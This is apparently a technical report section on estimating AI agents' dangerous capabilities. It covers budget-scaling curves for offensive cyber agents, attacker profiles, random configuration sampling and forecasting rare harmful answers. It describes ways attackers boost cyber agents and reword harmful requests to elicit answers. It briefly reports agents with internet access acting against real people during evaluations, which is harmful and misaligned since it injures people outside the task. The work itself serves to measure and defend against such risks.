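AISI's agents received more tokens but kept the same simple scaffold. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined what an adversary could do by also changing the agent, with no help from experts or stronger models. They tested an openly available model with 32 billion weights on 36 exercises from a security competition for high-school students. The budget was eight hours on one H100 (a data-centre chip) or the equivalent, which cost less than $36.

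Four of their methods leave the weights fixed:

- making repeated attempts at the same exercise;
- allowing more rounds of interaction within an attempt;
- having the model rewrite its prompt after each failure;
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow, using scores on separate practice exercises.

The fifth, self-training, fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs and so changes the weights.

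The baseline agent solved 58% of the exercises in a single attempt. The best result within the budget of 8 GPU-hours was more than 40% higher, which means above 81% if the gain is relative. It came from prompt rewriting, which did better than plain repetition and required no retraining. The budget allowed at most 15 rounds of rewriting or 33 plain repeats. Self-training raised the success rate of a single attempt but used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours.

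Part of the gain comes from comparing one attempt with many, which is fair only if the attacker can start over after failing. If the target locks accounts or blocks the attacker after a few errors, only the single-attempt results apply, and the cheap methods achieve less in those. Wei and colleagues also picked the best point for each method on the same 36 exercises, so the top score may be partly due to luck.

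### Reading a curve

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A log-linear fit, which is a straight line when the budget is on a logarithmic scale, has the form

J(b) = J(b₀) + β · log₁₀(b / b₀),

where β is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase. Here the budget grows 25-fold and the score by 25 points, so β is 25 / log₁₀ 25, or about 18. Each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If evaluators had measured several budgets in between and found them close to the line, they could reasonably estimate 23% at 20 million tokens, which lies inside the tested range.

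Extending the same line to a billion tokens gives 53%. That figure is a forecast, because it assumes that the agent's success rate will keep following the line. This cannot hold at every budget, since the line passes 100% at about 400 billion tokens and drops below zero at about 1 million.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where an agent's progress slows. They ran four agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program faster. They rated each agent's best solution so far on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead can expect to win ten games in eleven. They compared the agents with a baseline that makes independent attempts and keeps the best. Each of eleven such attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the best of ten beats a single further attempt ten times in eleven. For this baseline,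 ten times the computing therefore always adds 400 points.

Several agents beat that rate at small budgets, but with the problems pooled, all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. A line fitted to the early part of their curves would therefore have overestimated their later performance. A curve that flattens can also lead to an underestimate, because an attacker whose agent has stopped improving can start a new session. On one problem, splitting the 100 million tokens among three sessions gave a result 264 points better than one long session.

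Evaluators also can't assume that one model's curve will have the same shape as another's. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the freely downloadable model GLM-5.2 followed Opus 4.6's curve on the company network up to step 11, then stalled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that newer models unexpectedly succeeded on a harder range. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the two newer models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run.

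Brown wants safety evaluations to project performance at larger budgets, but concedes that the only sure way to know how a model behaves after a month is to run it for a month. AISI is developing methods to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. Until someone has checked such forecasts against results at the larger budgets, evaluators should mark where the measured part of the curve ends.

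### Attackers by money and skill

To use a curve, an evaluator must decide which budgets matter. RAND, a research organisation, defines five levels of operational capacity for groups that might steal model weights, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) surveys this scheme and others, and its authors know of no standard that covers both cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the three lowest levels to attackers who use AI. The last column below adds a rough estimate of how many runs like AISI's, at $10 each, each budget would buy if the attacker had no other expenses.

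| Level | People and time | Money | Runs at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, several days | up to $1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | One to three people | about $10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | About ten experienced professionals, several months | up to $1 million | 100,000 |

Even the amateur could afford ten times the $100 that Brown gives as the upper end for a usual safety evaluation. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one general index falls about 73-fold a year. Much of that drop comes from newer, more efficient models, so the cost of running a frozen model should fall more slowly, but a curve of capability against dollars will still go out of date. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting budgets in tokens as well as dollars.

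Attackers at these levels differ in skill as well as money, and a curve plotted against budget alone leaves skill out. One reply is that spending tokens takes little skill. AISI notes that operators needed no particular technical sophistication to achieve the gains on its ranges. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that an agent such as Claude Code can now write and run scripts on request, though some people may still find installing the agent daunting.

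A skilled group can build better scaffolds and step in when an agent goes wrong, so it is better to draw a separate curve for each kind of attacker, using the configurations that attacker could plausibly set up. The low-budget end then matters as much as the high-budget end, because it indicates what poorly funded people can do.

Budget is also only one of the things that can vary. The definition of J* accounts for this by taking the best configuration at each price, but the measured curves mostly vary the number of tokens and hold the rest fixed. Wei and colleagues got different results for the same money depending on how they spent it. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs on Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it was not. Attackers who can reliably check answers therefore need to be reported on a separate curve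 from those who can't.

Some options are hard to test. AISI used to give agents internet access during cyber evaluations because attackers would have it. After agents used that access to act against real people, AISI tightened its controls (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Evaluators who must restrict access for safety can note the restriction beside the curve, but they can't tell from the curve what the missing access would have added.

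### One simple scaffold

AISI chose simple methods so that others could reproduce them, and McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound. This limitation is most serious where a curve is flat, because someone who saw only that curve could easily conclude that the model couldn't do better. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the tokens added 0.3 points, but in the comparison described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher on that benchmark in Claude Code than in a standardised scaffold. The task samples and scaffolds differ, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other.

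Running several scaffolds at each budget and reporting the highest score would help. An expert team could tune the scaffolds with the elicitation methods of the previous section. If adding a new scaffold made the curve jump, that would show that the earlier ones had limited the model's performance. Each additional scaffold or budget requires more runs, and the curve still covers only the configurations that the team thought to try.

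## The case for random sampling of configurations

A team that tunes configurations by hand learns only about the ones it tries. Random sampling lets evaluators make an exact statistical statement about the rest. Oh, Batory and Heradio (2022), in *Finding Near-Optimal Configurations in Colossal Spaces with Statistical Guarantees*, recommend random sampling to engineers who want the fastest or smallest version of a program with many options. The engineers draw configurations at random, measure each one and keep the best. They can then calculate how highly it is likely to rank among all the configurations, including those nobody ran.

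The main advantage of random sampling is that it assumes little. The engineers don't need a theory of how the options work together or an expert's opinion about which ones matter. They know before they start how many configurations they will test, and an outsider can check that they drew the sample fairly. Oh and colleagues write only about software, so applying their result to the prompts, tools and scaffolds around a language model is an inference. But the proof uses only the ranking of the configurations, so it holds for a success rate as well as for a running time.

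### How many samples are enough

Imagine all the configurations lined up from best to worst, with the best at position 0 and the worst at position 1. Suppose for now that every measurement is exact. A uniform draw, which gives each configuration the same chance, is equally likely to land anywhere on the line. It misses the top fraction ρ with probability 1 − ρ, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − ρ)^n. The chance that the best of the n lies in the top fraction ρ is therefore

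1 − (1 − ρ)^n.

To reach a confidence c, the evaluator needs

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − ρ)

draws, rounded up. For the top 5% with 95% confidence this is ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so 59 draws are enough. The top 1% needs 299. (Oh and colleagues print 58 and 298 because they round to the nearest whole number.)

| Winner lies in the | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
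| top 10% | 22 draws | 29 | 44 |
| top 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| top 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| top 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The best of n draws falls outside the top fraction x with probability (1 − x)^n. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the best draw's average position, 1/(n + 1), so the best of 99 draws is at the top 1% mark on average. But the standard deviation is almost as large as the average, and the best of 99 draws falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report the confidence formula rather than the average.

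The same reasoning applies to a danger threshold. Suppose none of 299 randomly drawn configurations crosses it. If more than 1% of the configurations in the space crossed it, the chance of this result would be less than 5%. The evaluator can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most 1% do.

### Why the size of the space drops out

Neither formula contains the number of configurations. A random draw has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5% whether the space holds ten thousand configurations or a trillion. Opinion polls have the same property, since a thousand randomly chosen voters represent a large country about as well as a small one. Oh and colleagues found by simulation that the formulas are accurate once a space has about 1,000 configurations.

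Zine and colleagues counted 9.37 trillion text-generation configurations. Drawing 59 of them at random gives a 95% chance that at least one is in the top 5%. But that top 5% contains about 470 billion configurations, and nearly all of them could be better than the best one drawn.

Measuring configurations takes far longer than drawing them. For JHipster, a tool that generates web applications, Oh and colleagues drew all 26,256 valid configurations in under five seconds. Building and testing them had taken other researchers 4,376 hours of computing. A government institute can still afford to test 59 or 299 configurations of an AI agent. At AISI's average of $10 a run, running each configuration once on each of 40 tasks would cost $23,600 for 59 configurations and about $120,000 for 299.

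### Uniform draws when options conflict

Options often depend on one another, which makes uniform sampling harder. For example, with three yes/no options (network access, a browsing tool that needs the network, and memory), only six of the eight combinations are valid. If an evaluator tosses a coin for network access and then chooses uniformly among the valid configurations that remain, each of the two configurations without the network has a one in four chance of being chosen, while each of the four with it has a one in eight chance.

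Oh and colleagues correct for this by writing the constraints as a logical formula and using a program to count its solutions. In the example, four of the six valid configurations have network access, so they switch it on with probability 4/6. They then fix that choice, count again, and set the next option in the same way. Each valid configuration ends up with probability 1/6. One tool that works like this, BDDSampler, drew 1,000 configurations of a car maker's product line in about 12 seconds, from a space of roughly 10^1441. Linux, whose space Oh and colleagues put at more than 10^2200, is still too large to sample this way.

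A program may not sample uniformly even if the method it implements has been proven uniform. In *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*, Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025) ran five statistical tests on seven samplers, and only UniGen3 tested as uniform. Oh and colleagues had described UniGen3 as giving up uniformity to handle larger spaces. The six that failed included Smarch, which Oh had helped develop. BDDSampler was not tested.

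Evaluators of AI systems can probably avoid this dispute. If there are only a few dozen options and few conflicts between them, evaluators can turn each option on or off by coin toss and throw away any invalid configurations. This samples uniformly from the valid configurations, and in the example only a quarter of the draws are discarded.

### Recursive random search

Recursive random search uses the results of earlier draws, which plain random sampling ignores. Engineers measure a batch of random configurations and list the settings that the two best share. They fix each shared setting that a statistical test links to better performance across the sample, then draw the next batch from the remaining configurations. They repeat this until a round yields no new setting or few enough configurations remain to measure them all.

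Recursive search could greatly reduce the number of draws needed. The best of nine random draws lies on average in the top 10% of configurations. If engineers could take nine more draws from that top tenth alone, the best of those would lie on average in the top 1% of the whole space, for a total of 18 draws instead of 99. In practice the narrowed space never coincides with the top tenth, and fixing one setting at the wrong value can exclude the best configuration, so recursive search has no guarantee of its own.

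Oh and colleagues suggest running both searches and keeping the better result. In their example, the searches share the first 50 draws and then get 200 more each. With 95% confidence, the best of the 250 uniform draws is in the top 1.2% of configurations, and the better result from the two searches is at least as good.

### Random search against learned models

Engineers more often use the measured sample to train a predictive model, then pick the configuration with the best predicted performance. Oh et al. compared this method with random search on three programs. Other researchers had already measured every configuration of these programs, so Oh et al. knew the true rank of each pick.

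| Program | Options | Configurations | Best learned model against recursive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BerkeleyDB (database) | 18 | 2,560 | better |
| 7z (file compression) | 44 | 68,640 | better |
| VP9 (video encoding) | 42 | 216,000 | worse |

The researchers tested a neural network called DeepPerf and five variants of SPLConqueror, which fits a linear formula with terms for options and their combinations. Most samples had 50 to 1,000 configurations, and they repeated each experiment 100 times. They gave the models an advantage by searching the whole space for the configuration with the best predicted performance, which nobody could do in a very large space.

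DeepPerf's picks ranked below those of plain random search at every sample size on all three programs. SPLConqueror did worse than plain random search in 28 of 45 comparisons. One of its variants beat recursive random search on BerkeleyDB and 7z, but none beat either plain or recursive random search on VP9. An engineer could not have known beforehand which variant to choose. With more than 200 measurements, recursive random search returned configurations in the top 0.2% on average, while the formula for plain random search gives 0.5%. With batches of 20 or fewer, recursive random search usually did worse than plain random search.

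Smaller prediction errors did not reliably lead to better picks. DeepPerf was the more accurate predictor, with median errors of 3.7% on BerkeleyDB and 17.5% on VP9, yet its picks were often poor. Oh and colleagues think a few hundred measurements are too few to predict a whole space well but enough to find one good configuration. Their comparison is strong evidence that random search can find good configurations in spaces of this size. It doesn't show which method is better for an evaluator who wants predicted scores for configurations nobody has run.

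### Setting aside the best few per cent

Researchers in algorithm configuration independently reached a matching guarantee. They tune programs that solve hard search problems, such as finding inputs that make an electronic circuit produce a given output. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (Schede, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Kleinberg and colleagues (2017). Finding the best configuration in a huge space may take impractically long, so the researchers set aside the best fraction γ of configurations and aim to match the best of the rest.

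Graham and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration for Infinite Parameter Spaces*, define this for scores between 0 and 1, which suits a success rate. Write U for a configuration's true average score and OPT^γ for the best score left after setting aside the top γ. A configuration is (ε, γ)-optimal if

U ≥ OPT^γ − ε.

The ε allows for measurement error, which the rank formulas do not include. Suppose an evaluator establishes that a winner is (ε, γ)-optimal with γ = 5% and ε = 3 points, and its true success rate is 40%. Then OPT^γ is at most 43%, so at most 5% of configurations can have true success rates above 43%.

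Measurement error greatly increases the number of runs needed for the guarantee. Suppose an evaluator wants to know the success rates of 59 configurations to within 5 points, with 95% confidence that all 59 are right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for this purpose, gives about 1,550 runs of each configuration, or more than 90,000 in all. Graham and Leyton-Brown reduce the work by repeatedly running whichever configuration could still be the best and running the poor ones less. When they tested this on fixed sets of configurations, it often took a tenth of the time needed to treat all configurations equally.

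In *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025) alternate between configurations proposed by a learned model and configurations drawn at random. The random half preserves the guarantee, but the method may need up to twice as many configurations. When tuning programs that solve logic problems, the new version performed about as well as SMAC, a widely used tuner with no guarantee. An evaluator could copy this arrangement by having experts propose half of the configurations.

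### How much better the missed configurations could be

Oh and colleagues describe the best configuration in their sample as "within x% of optimal", meaning that it ranks in the top x% of all configurations. How far its performance falls short of the optimum depends on how quickly performance drops from the best configuration to lower-ranked ones.

For BerkeleyDB, 7z and VP9, the curve is nearly flat at the top, so going from the top 5% to the top 1% gains little. Oh and colleagues also searched two much larger spaces for the smallest build: axTLS (a security library with 2 × 10^12 configurations) and ToyBox (a set of Linux tools with 1.4 × 10^81). Both curves were steep at the top, so a few configurations were much better than the rest. For axTLS, a sample of 200 didn't show the steep part, which appeared only when they plotted 46,250 configurations. An evaluator who samples 59 or 299 configurations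 of an AI system might likewise miss a small group of much more capable ones.

To turn a rank into a score, the evaluator has to assume something about that group. *AC-Band* (2022) assumes that configurations within ε of the best make up at least a share α of the space. The sample-size formula then applies with α in place of ρ. If 5% of configurations come within 3 points of the best, then with 95% confidence 59 draws include at least one of them, so the maximum is at most 3 points above the best true score in the sample. This ceiling depends on the 5% figure, which the evaluator has no good way to check from the sample.

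Knowing a program's internal structure can make the assumption unnecessary. *Learning to Optimize Computational Resources* (2019) gives an example from a standard method for solving optimisation problems, where an algorithm that exploits this structure finds the best setting. Uniform sampling would guarantee only a setting in the top γ. No such structure is known for how a language model's success rate depends on its prompt.

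### What "uniform" means for a prompt

"The top 5%" has a definite meaning only once the evaluator has defined the full set of configurations. Since nobody can list every prompt, the evaluator has to declare a distribution, meaning a procedure that generates configurations with known probabilities. It could be a weighted list of prompt styles, tools and token limits, or a language model that writes prompts from a fixed instruction. Graham and Leyton-Brown's guarantee holds for any declared distribution, but "the top 5%" then means the top 5% of what that procedure generates.

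The choice of sampling distribution can decide the result. If one of 20 listed prompt styles brings out a dangerous ability, 59 random draws have a 95% chance of including it. Adding 80 useless styles to the list lowers that chance to 45%, although the model is just as dangerous. An evaluator who wants a low score could pad the list in this way, so it would be sensible to publish the distribution before sampling and let outsiders criticise it.

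Small changes in wording can also greatly change how a model responds. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. The rewrites often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. That probability measures willingness to answer rather than skill, but the result suggests that two reasonable lists of prompts could give very different best scores.

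*Procrastinating with Confidence* (2019) assumes that a sample of n configurations is representative of the space, so it takes the best of them to represent the top 1/n. For AI systems, the evaluator has to ask whether the sample represents the configurations that attackers would use.

### Attackers who search

Oh and colleagues found that on axTLS and ToyBox, recursive search with 200 or more configurations usually found a smaller build than the best of 46,250 uniform random draws, which has an expected rank in the top 0.002%. An attacker who searched that well instead of sampling at random would routinely find one of the few configurations that the percentile guarantee leaves out. Graham and colleagues accept the same limit for software, noting that random sampling will almost never find good configurations if they are rare enough.

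Random sampling is a poor substitute for expert elicitation, but it can check the result and estimate how common better configurations are, which expert elicitation alone cannot do. Suppose a team tunes a configuration to a 45% success rate, then draws 299 others at random from a distribution it declared in advance. If any of them scores clearly higher on fresh runs, the team missed a better configuration. If none beats 45%, the team can state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of configurations drawn from that distribution would, provided it measured the scores accurately.

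### Rare combinations

Rare successes are a particular problem when several options must be right at once. An agent might fail unless it has a working browser, a place to run code, a large token budget and notes that survive a long session. If success requires particular settings of k yes/no options, and each draw sets every option by coin toss, a draw has a 2^−k chance of getting all k right.

| Settings that must all be right | Share of the space | Chance that 59 draws find one | Chance that 299 draws find one | Draws needed for 95% |
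|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 23 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 85% | over 99.9% | 95 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 37% | 90% | 382 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 25% | 3,067 |

The percentile guarantee still holds for ten settings, so the best of 59 random draws probably lies in the top 5% of configurations. But if only one configuration in a thousand works, nearly all of that top 5% are failures, and the best draw may be one of them.

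An attacker's advantage over random sampling depends on whether partial progress is visible. If each correct setting gets the agent a little further, an attacker who reads the records can fix ten wrong settings in roughly ten steps. But if nothing improves until all ten are right, the records don't show which changes helped, and the attacker may do no better than chance.

Evaluators can improve their odds by declaring a distribution that favours settings they expect to help. If each of the ten options takes the right value 80% of the time instead of 50%, the share of successful configurations rises from 0.1% to about 11%, and 59 draws have a 99.9% chance of including one. Evaluators could also fix the obviously useful options, such as working tools, and sample only the doubtful ones. Both approaches rely on some of the expert judgement that random sampling was supposed to make unnecessary,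 and they help only if the experts are right about which settings matter.

### Estimating the height of the tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. If an evaluator can tell which pattern applies, the best scores in a small sample give some indication of how much higher scores would go in a larger sample.

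Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast harmful answers. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests before release, while users later send millions. The researchers therefore wanted to predict the most successful request in a large set from the results of a small one. For each request they estimated p, the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, and converted it to a score:

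ψ = −log(−log p).

They then took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line, assuming that among the highest scores

log(share of requests scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

Setting the share to 1/n gives a forecast for the best of n requests. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the best request in a hundred succeeds with probability 10^−4 and the best in a thousand with probability 10^−3, so that −log p (base 10) falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The forecast for the best of ten thousand requests is 10^−2.25, or 0.56%, and for the best of a hundred thousand it is about 2.1%.

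Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. For each subject, a language model wrote 100,000 requests from one instruction. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these requests and forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Overall, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, as did 86% of those that used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000.

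The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores. Larger samples reduced the average error from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 requests to 1.3 with 1,000.

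Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when some request would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues later found a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with less computation, but it needs access to the weights. They used 30% of their rewritten requests to accurately predict how likely the worst of the remaining 70% was to cross a given threshold. They split the rewrites at random, so nearly every question must have appeared in both parts, which made the prediction easier than it would be for new questions.

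These experiments extrapolate over a single configuration option, the wording of the request. Extending the method to tools, scaffolds and budgets is an inference that depends on several further conditions.

A forecast from random sampling holds only if the people who later use the model draw configurations from the same distribution as the evaluator. Jones and colleagues assumed that adversaries do not adapt, and named adaptation as an open problem. A forecast for the best of 100,000 random configurations is somewhat useful for estimating what an attacker could find by deliberate search, but nobody knows how many random draws would match a month of skilled work.

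The evaluator would also have to measure the highest scores accurately. An agent's success rate is estimated from repeated runs, so the ten highest of several hundred noisy scores will include some that were high partly by luck. A line through them would start too high and could have the wrong slope. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts depended noticeably on which requests happened to be in the sample, even though they could calculate most of the probabilities directly.

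The best configurations in the sample would also have to succeed for the same reasons as the better ones outside it, because a smooth line can't predict a sudden jump. If an agent needs ten settings to be right before it can finish a task, the ten highest scores among 299 draws will probably all come from agents with at least one setting wrong, and the fitted line won't show the effect of correcting the last one. This happens in ordinary software too. The 200 configurations of axTLS didn't reveal the steep section.

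Even if all these conditions held, the line would keep rising as n grows, reaching a forecast success rate close to 100% for a large enough n, so it would not give an upper limit. Evaluators would therefore have to report the number of draws with every forecast. They could test the method by fitting the line to the ten best of 100 configurations, forecasting the best of 1,000, and then running all 1,000 to compare the result with the forecast.

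## The case for modelling options and their interactions

Random sampling lets an evaluator state how highly the best configuration in a sample probably ranks, but it doesn't show which options made that configuration good. To find out, engineers fit a formula to the configurations they have measured. The formula gives each option an effect, corrects for options whose effects change when they are combined, and predicts the performance of configurations nobody has run. If such a formula showed that an AI agent's search tool mattered but its prompt style did not, the evaluator could use the remaining runs to test the search tool. Nearly all the evidence for this method comes from ordinary software, so its usefulness for agents and dangerous capabilities is an inference.

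### Performance-influence models

Engineers call the formula a performance-influence model. Write xᵢ = 1 if option i is on and xᵢ = 0 if it is off. The predicted performance is then

f(x) = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ βᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

The constant β₀ is the performance with every option off, and βᵢ is the change from switching on option i alone. The pair term βᵢⱼ is the extra change when i and j are both on. Triple and higher terms correct for larger combinations in the same way.

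Kolesnikov, Apel and colleagues (2017), in *On the Relation of External and Internal Feature Interactions*, give the example of an audio-streaming server that can serve 100 listeners at once with every option off. Compression alone lowers this capacity by 15, and so does encryption alone. Using both lowers it by only 20, to 80, because compressed data is quicker to encrypt. The separate reductions add up to 30, so the pair term is +10.

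A pair term can also reveal an option that seems useless by itself. Velez, Jamshidi and colleagues (2021), in *White-Box Analysis over Machine Learning*, describe a small program whose running time in seconds is

8 + 15A + 10C + 3AB + 30AC.

Option B has no effect unless option A is on, so testing B alone would miss its effect. A alone adds 15 seconds and C alone adds 10, but together they add 55.

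### Tools and retrieval together

In an invented example, an agent solves 20% of a set of tasks with neither tools nor retrieval, 35% with tools, 25% with retrieval and 60% with both. Tools alone add 15 points and retrieval alone adds 5, so adding the separate gains predicts 40%. The other 20 points are the interaction. The percentage solved is 20 + 15T + 5R + 20TR, where T is 1 with tools and 0 without, and R is the same for retrieval. This could happen if retrieval finds the right method and the tools let the agent carry it out.

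How much each option adds now depends on whether the other is present. Tools add 15 points without retrieval and 35 with it, so their main effect, the average of the two, is 25. Retrieval adds 5 points without tools and 25 with them, for a main effect of 15. An evaluator who tested retrieval only by itself might drop it because it added just 5 points, although removing it from the full configuration would lower the score from 60% to 35%.

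Interactions are harder to measure than single scores. The estimate here is 60 − 35 − 25 + 20 = 20 points, so it combines the errors in all four scores. If each score comes from 40 independent attempts, the 95% margin of error is about 28 points, so the evaluator can't distinguish a 20-point interaction from zero. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes more than 300 attempts per configuration.

### Percentage points or log-odds

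The 40% prediction assumes that gains add in percentage points. Statisticians often add them on the log-odds scale instead. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their logarithm, so adding log-odds means multiplying odds.

In the example, tools raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.54, a factor of 2.15, and retrieval raises them to 0.33, a factor of 1.33. Multiplying 0.25 by both factors gives odds of 0.72, or a success rate of about 42%. The interaction is then 18 points instead of 20, so the choice of scale makes little difference here. It makes more difference near 0% and 100%:

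| Neither option | First only | Second only | Both, adding points | Both, adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 25% | 40% | 42% |
| 1% | 4% | 4% | 7% | 15% |
| 80% | 90% | 95% | 105% | 98% |

Adding points can predict an impossible score, as in the last row. In the middle row, the two predictions differ by a factor of two. If the agent scored 15% with both options, one evaluator would report an interaction of 8 points and the other would report none. Both would be right, because an interaction is a departure from the evaluator's chosen rule for combining effects. A model just beginning to show a dangerous capability will score in this low range, so evaluators should name the scale they used.

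The log-odds scale also has a problem with scores of exactly zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. No successes in 40 attempts then becomes a rate of 1.2%, and none in 400 becomes 0.12%, so the starting point depends on how many attempts the evaluator made. If an agent needs both tools and retrieval to succeed, it will score zero with either one alone. The predicted score for the combination is then near zero on both scales, and evaluators can find the error only by testing the two options together.

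### Choosing the terms

Twenty yes/no options give 20 single terms, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The complete formula has 1,048,576 terms, as many as there are configurations. Ordinary regression needs at least as many measured configurations as terms. The last column below assumes, as before, 40 tasks for each configuration and $10 for each run.

| Terms included | Number of terms | Cost of measuring that many configurations |
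|---|---|---|
| Constant and single options | 21 | $8,400 |
| Also pairs | 211 | $84,400 |
| Also triples | 1,351 | $540,400 |
| All | 1,048,576 | $419 million |

Engineers can avoid most of this work if most of the terms are close to zero and they can find the ones that aren't. SPLConqueror, the tool by Norbert Siegmund and colleagues that Oh and colleagues compared with random search, finds them by forward selection. As Kolesnikov and colleagues describe it, the program lists the options and combinations that could enter the formula. It tries adding each one, refitting the formula by regression each time, and keeps the term that reduces the prediction error most. It repeats this until the formula is accurate enough or no remaining term improves it.

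With the four scores for tools and retrieval, this procedure would start from their average, 35%, which has a root-mean-square error of about 15 points. It would first add a term for tools and retrieval together, which cuts the error to 5.4 points, and then a term for tools, which cuts it to 1.8 and gives the formula 22.5 + 12.5T + 25TR. If the evaluator had asked for an error below 2 points, the procedure would stop there and leave out the effect of retrieval alone, so a missing term doesn't prove that an option has no effect.

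A program's source code can help engineers decide which pairs of options to check. Kolesnikov and colleagues measured the performance of every configuration of the encryption library mbedTLS and the database SQLite, then read the code to confirm that the interactions were real. Options that interacted in performance also passed control to one another in the code, which let the researchers rule out many other pairs. Their attempts to predict interactions automatically mostly failed.

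This shortcut would probably help less with an AI agent. Most of the agent's options change the text the model reads, so almost any two could interact inside the model, where there is no readable code to inspect.

### Which configurations to measure

The simplest sampling plan switches on one option at a time. For 20 options, it needs 21 configurations, including the baseline, and measures no interactions. Adding a configuration for every pair brings the total to 211 and gives an estimate of the interaction between each pair, but only with all the other options off.

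Pairwise coverage needs far fewer configurations. It requires only that every combination of settings for every two options appear somewhere in the sample. One configuration can cover many pairs, so eight well-chosen ones are enough for 20 yes/no options. The method works well for finding a pair of settings that makes a program crash, or a pair that is enough on its own for an agent to succeed. It can't produce a full formula, because eight scores are too few to estimate 20 separate effects.

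The general version, t-wise coverage, includes every combination of settings for every group of t options, which takes at least 2ᵗ configurations. If success depends on ten settings at once, a plan guaranteed to include the right combination needs at least 1,024 configurations, and usually many more.

Uniform random sampling rarely picks configurations with very few or very many options switched on. With 20 options, about 96% of draws have between 6 and 14 on. Distance-based sampling corrects this by first picking how many options to switch on, giving each number a similar chance, and then drawing a configuration of that size. The sample then includes configurations with few options on, which help isolate the effects of single options, and configurations with many on, which may contain higher-order interactions.

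A fractional factorial design tests a balanced fraction of all the combinations of options. Each option is on in half the runs, and every run contributes to the estimate of every main effect. This uses the data much more efficiently than changing one option at a time, but some effects cannot be separated from each other.

### Aliasing: three options in four runs

Suppose the evaluator adds a third option, memory, that does nothing at all. Testing all eight combinations is too expensive, so the evaluator runs this balanced half:

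| Tools | Retrieval | Memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | on | 20% |
| on | off | off | 35% |
| off | on | off | 25% |
| on | on | on | 60% |

The average score is 40% with memory on and 30% with it off, but the whole 10-point difference comes from the interaction between tools and retrieval. In this design, memory is on exactly when tools and retrieval are both on or both off, so the same calculation gives both the effect of memory and that interaction. Statisticians call such effects aliased. The evaluator can separate them by running the other four combinations, but not by repeating these four runs or analysing their scores differently.

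With a larger design of 40 well-chosen configurations, an evaluator can estimate the main effects of 20 options without mixing them up with the interaction between any pair. Pair interactions are still mixed up with one another, and main effects with some three-way interactions, so the design is reliable only if interactions among three or more options are small.

### What carries over to another workload

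If measurements from one setting also held in another, evaluators could learn about options on cheap, harmless tasks and reuse the results. In *Transfer Learning for Performance Modeling of Configurable Systems*, Jamshidi, Siegmund and colleagues (2017) measured four programs before and after 36 changes of hardware, workload or software version. In about a third of the cases, the old and new measurements were correlated closely enough for a linear formula to convert one to the other. This was true of most changes between stable machines. For the video encoder x264, the correlation across new versions was close to zero.

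Parts of the model carried over more often than the whole. Slightly more than half of the options mattered, most of them both before and after the change. Depending on the program, 6–28% of the possible pairs of options interacted, and 72–96% of those interactions appeared in both environments. Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that interactions typically keep their strength as well, but for the compiler SaC, the correlation between the strengths under two workloads was −0.52.

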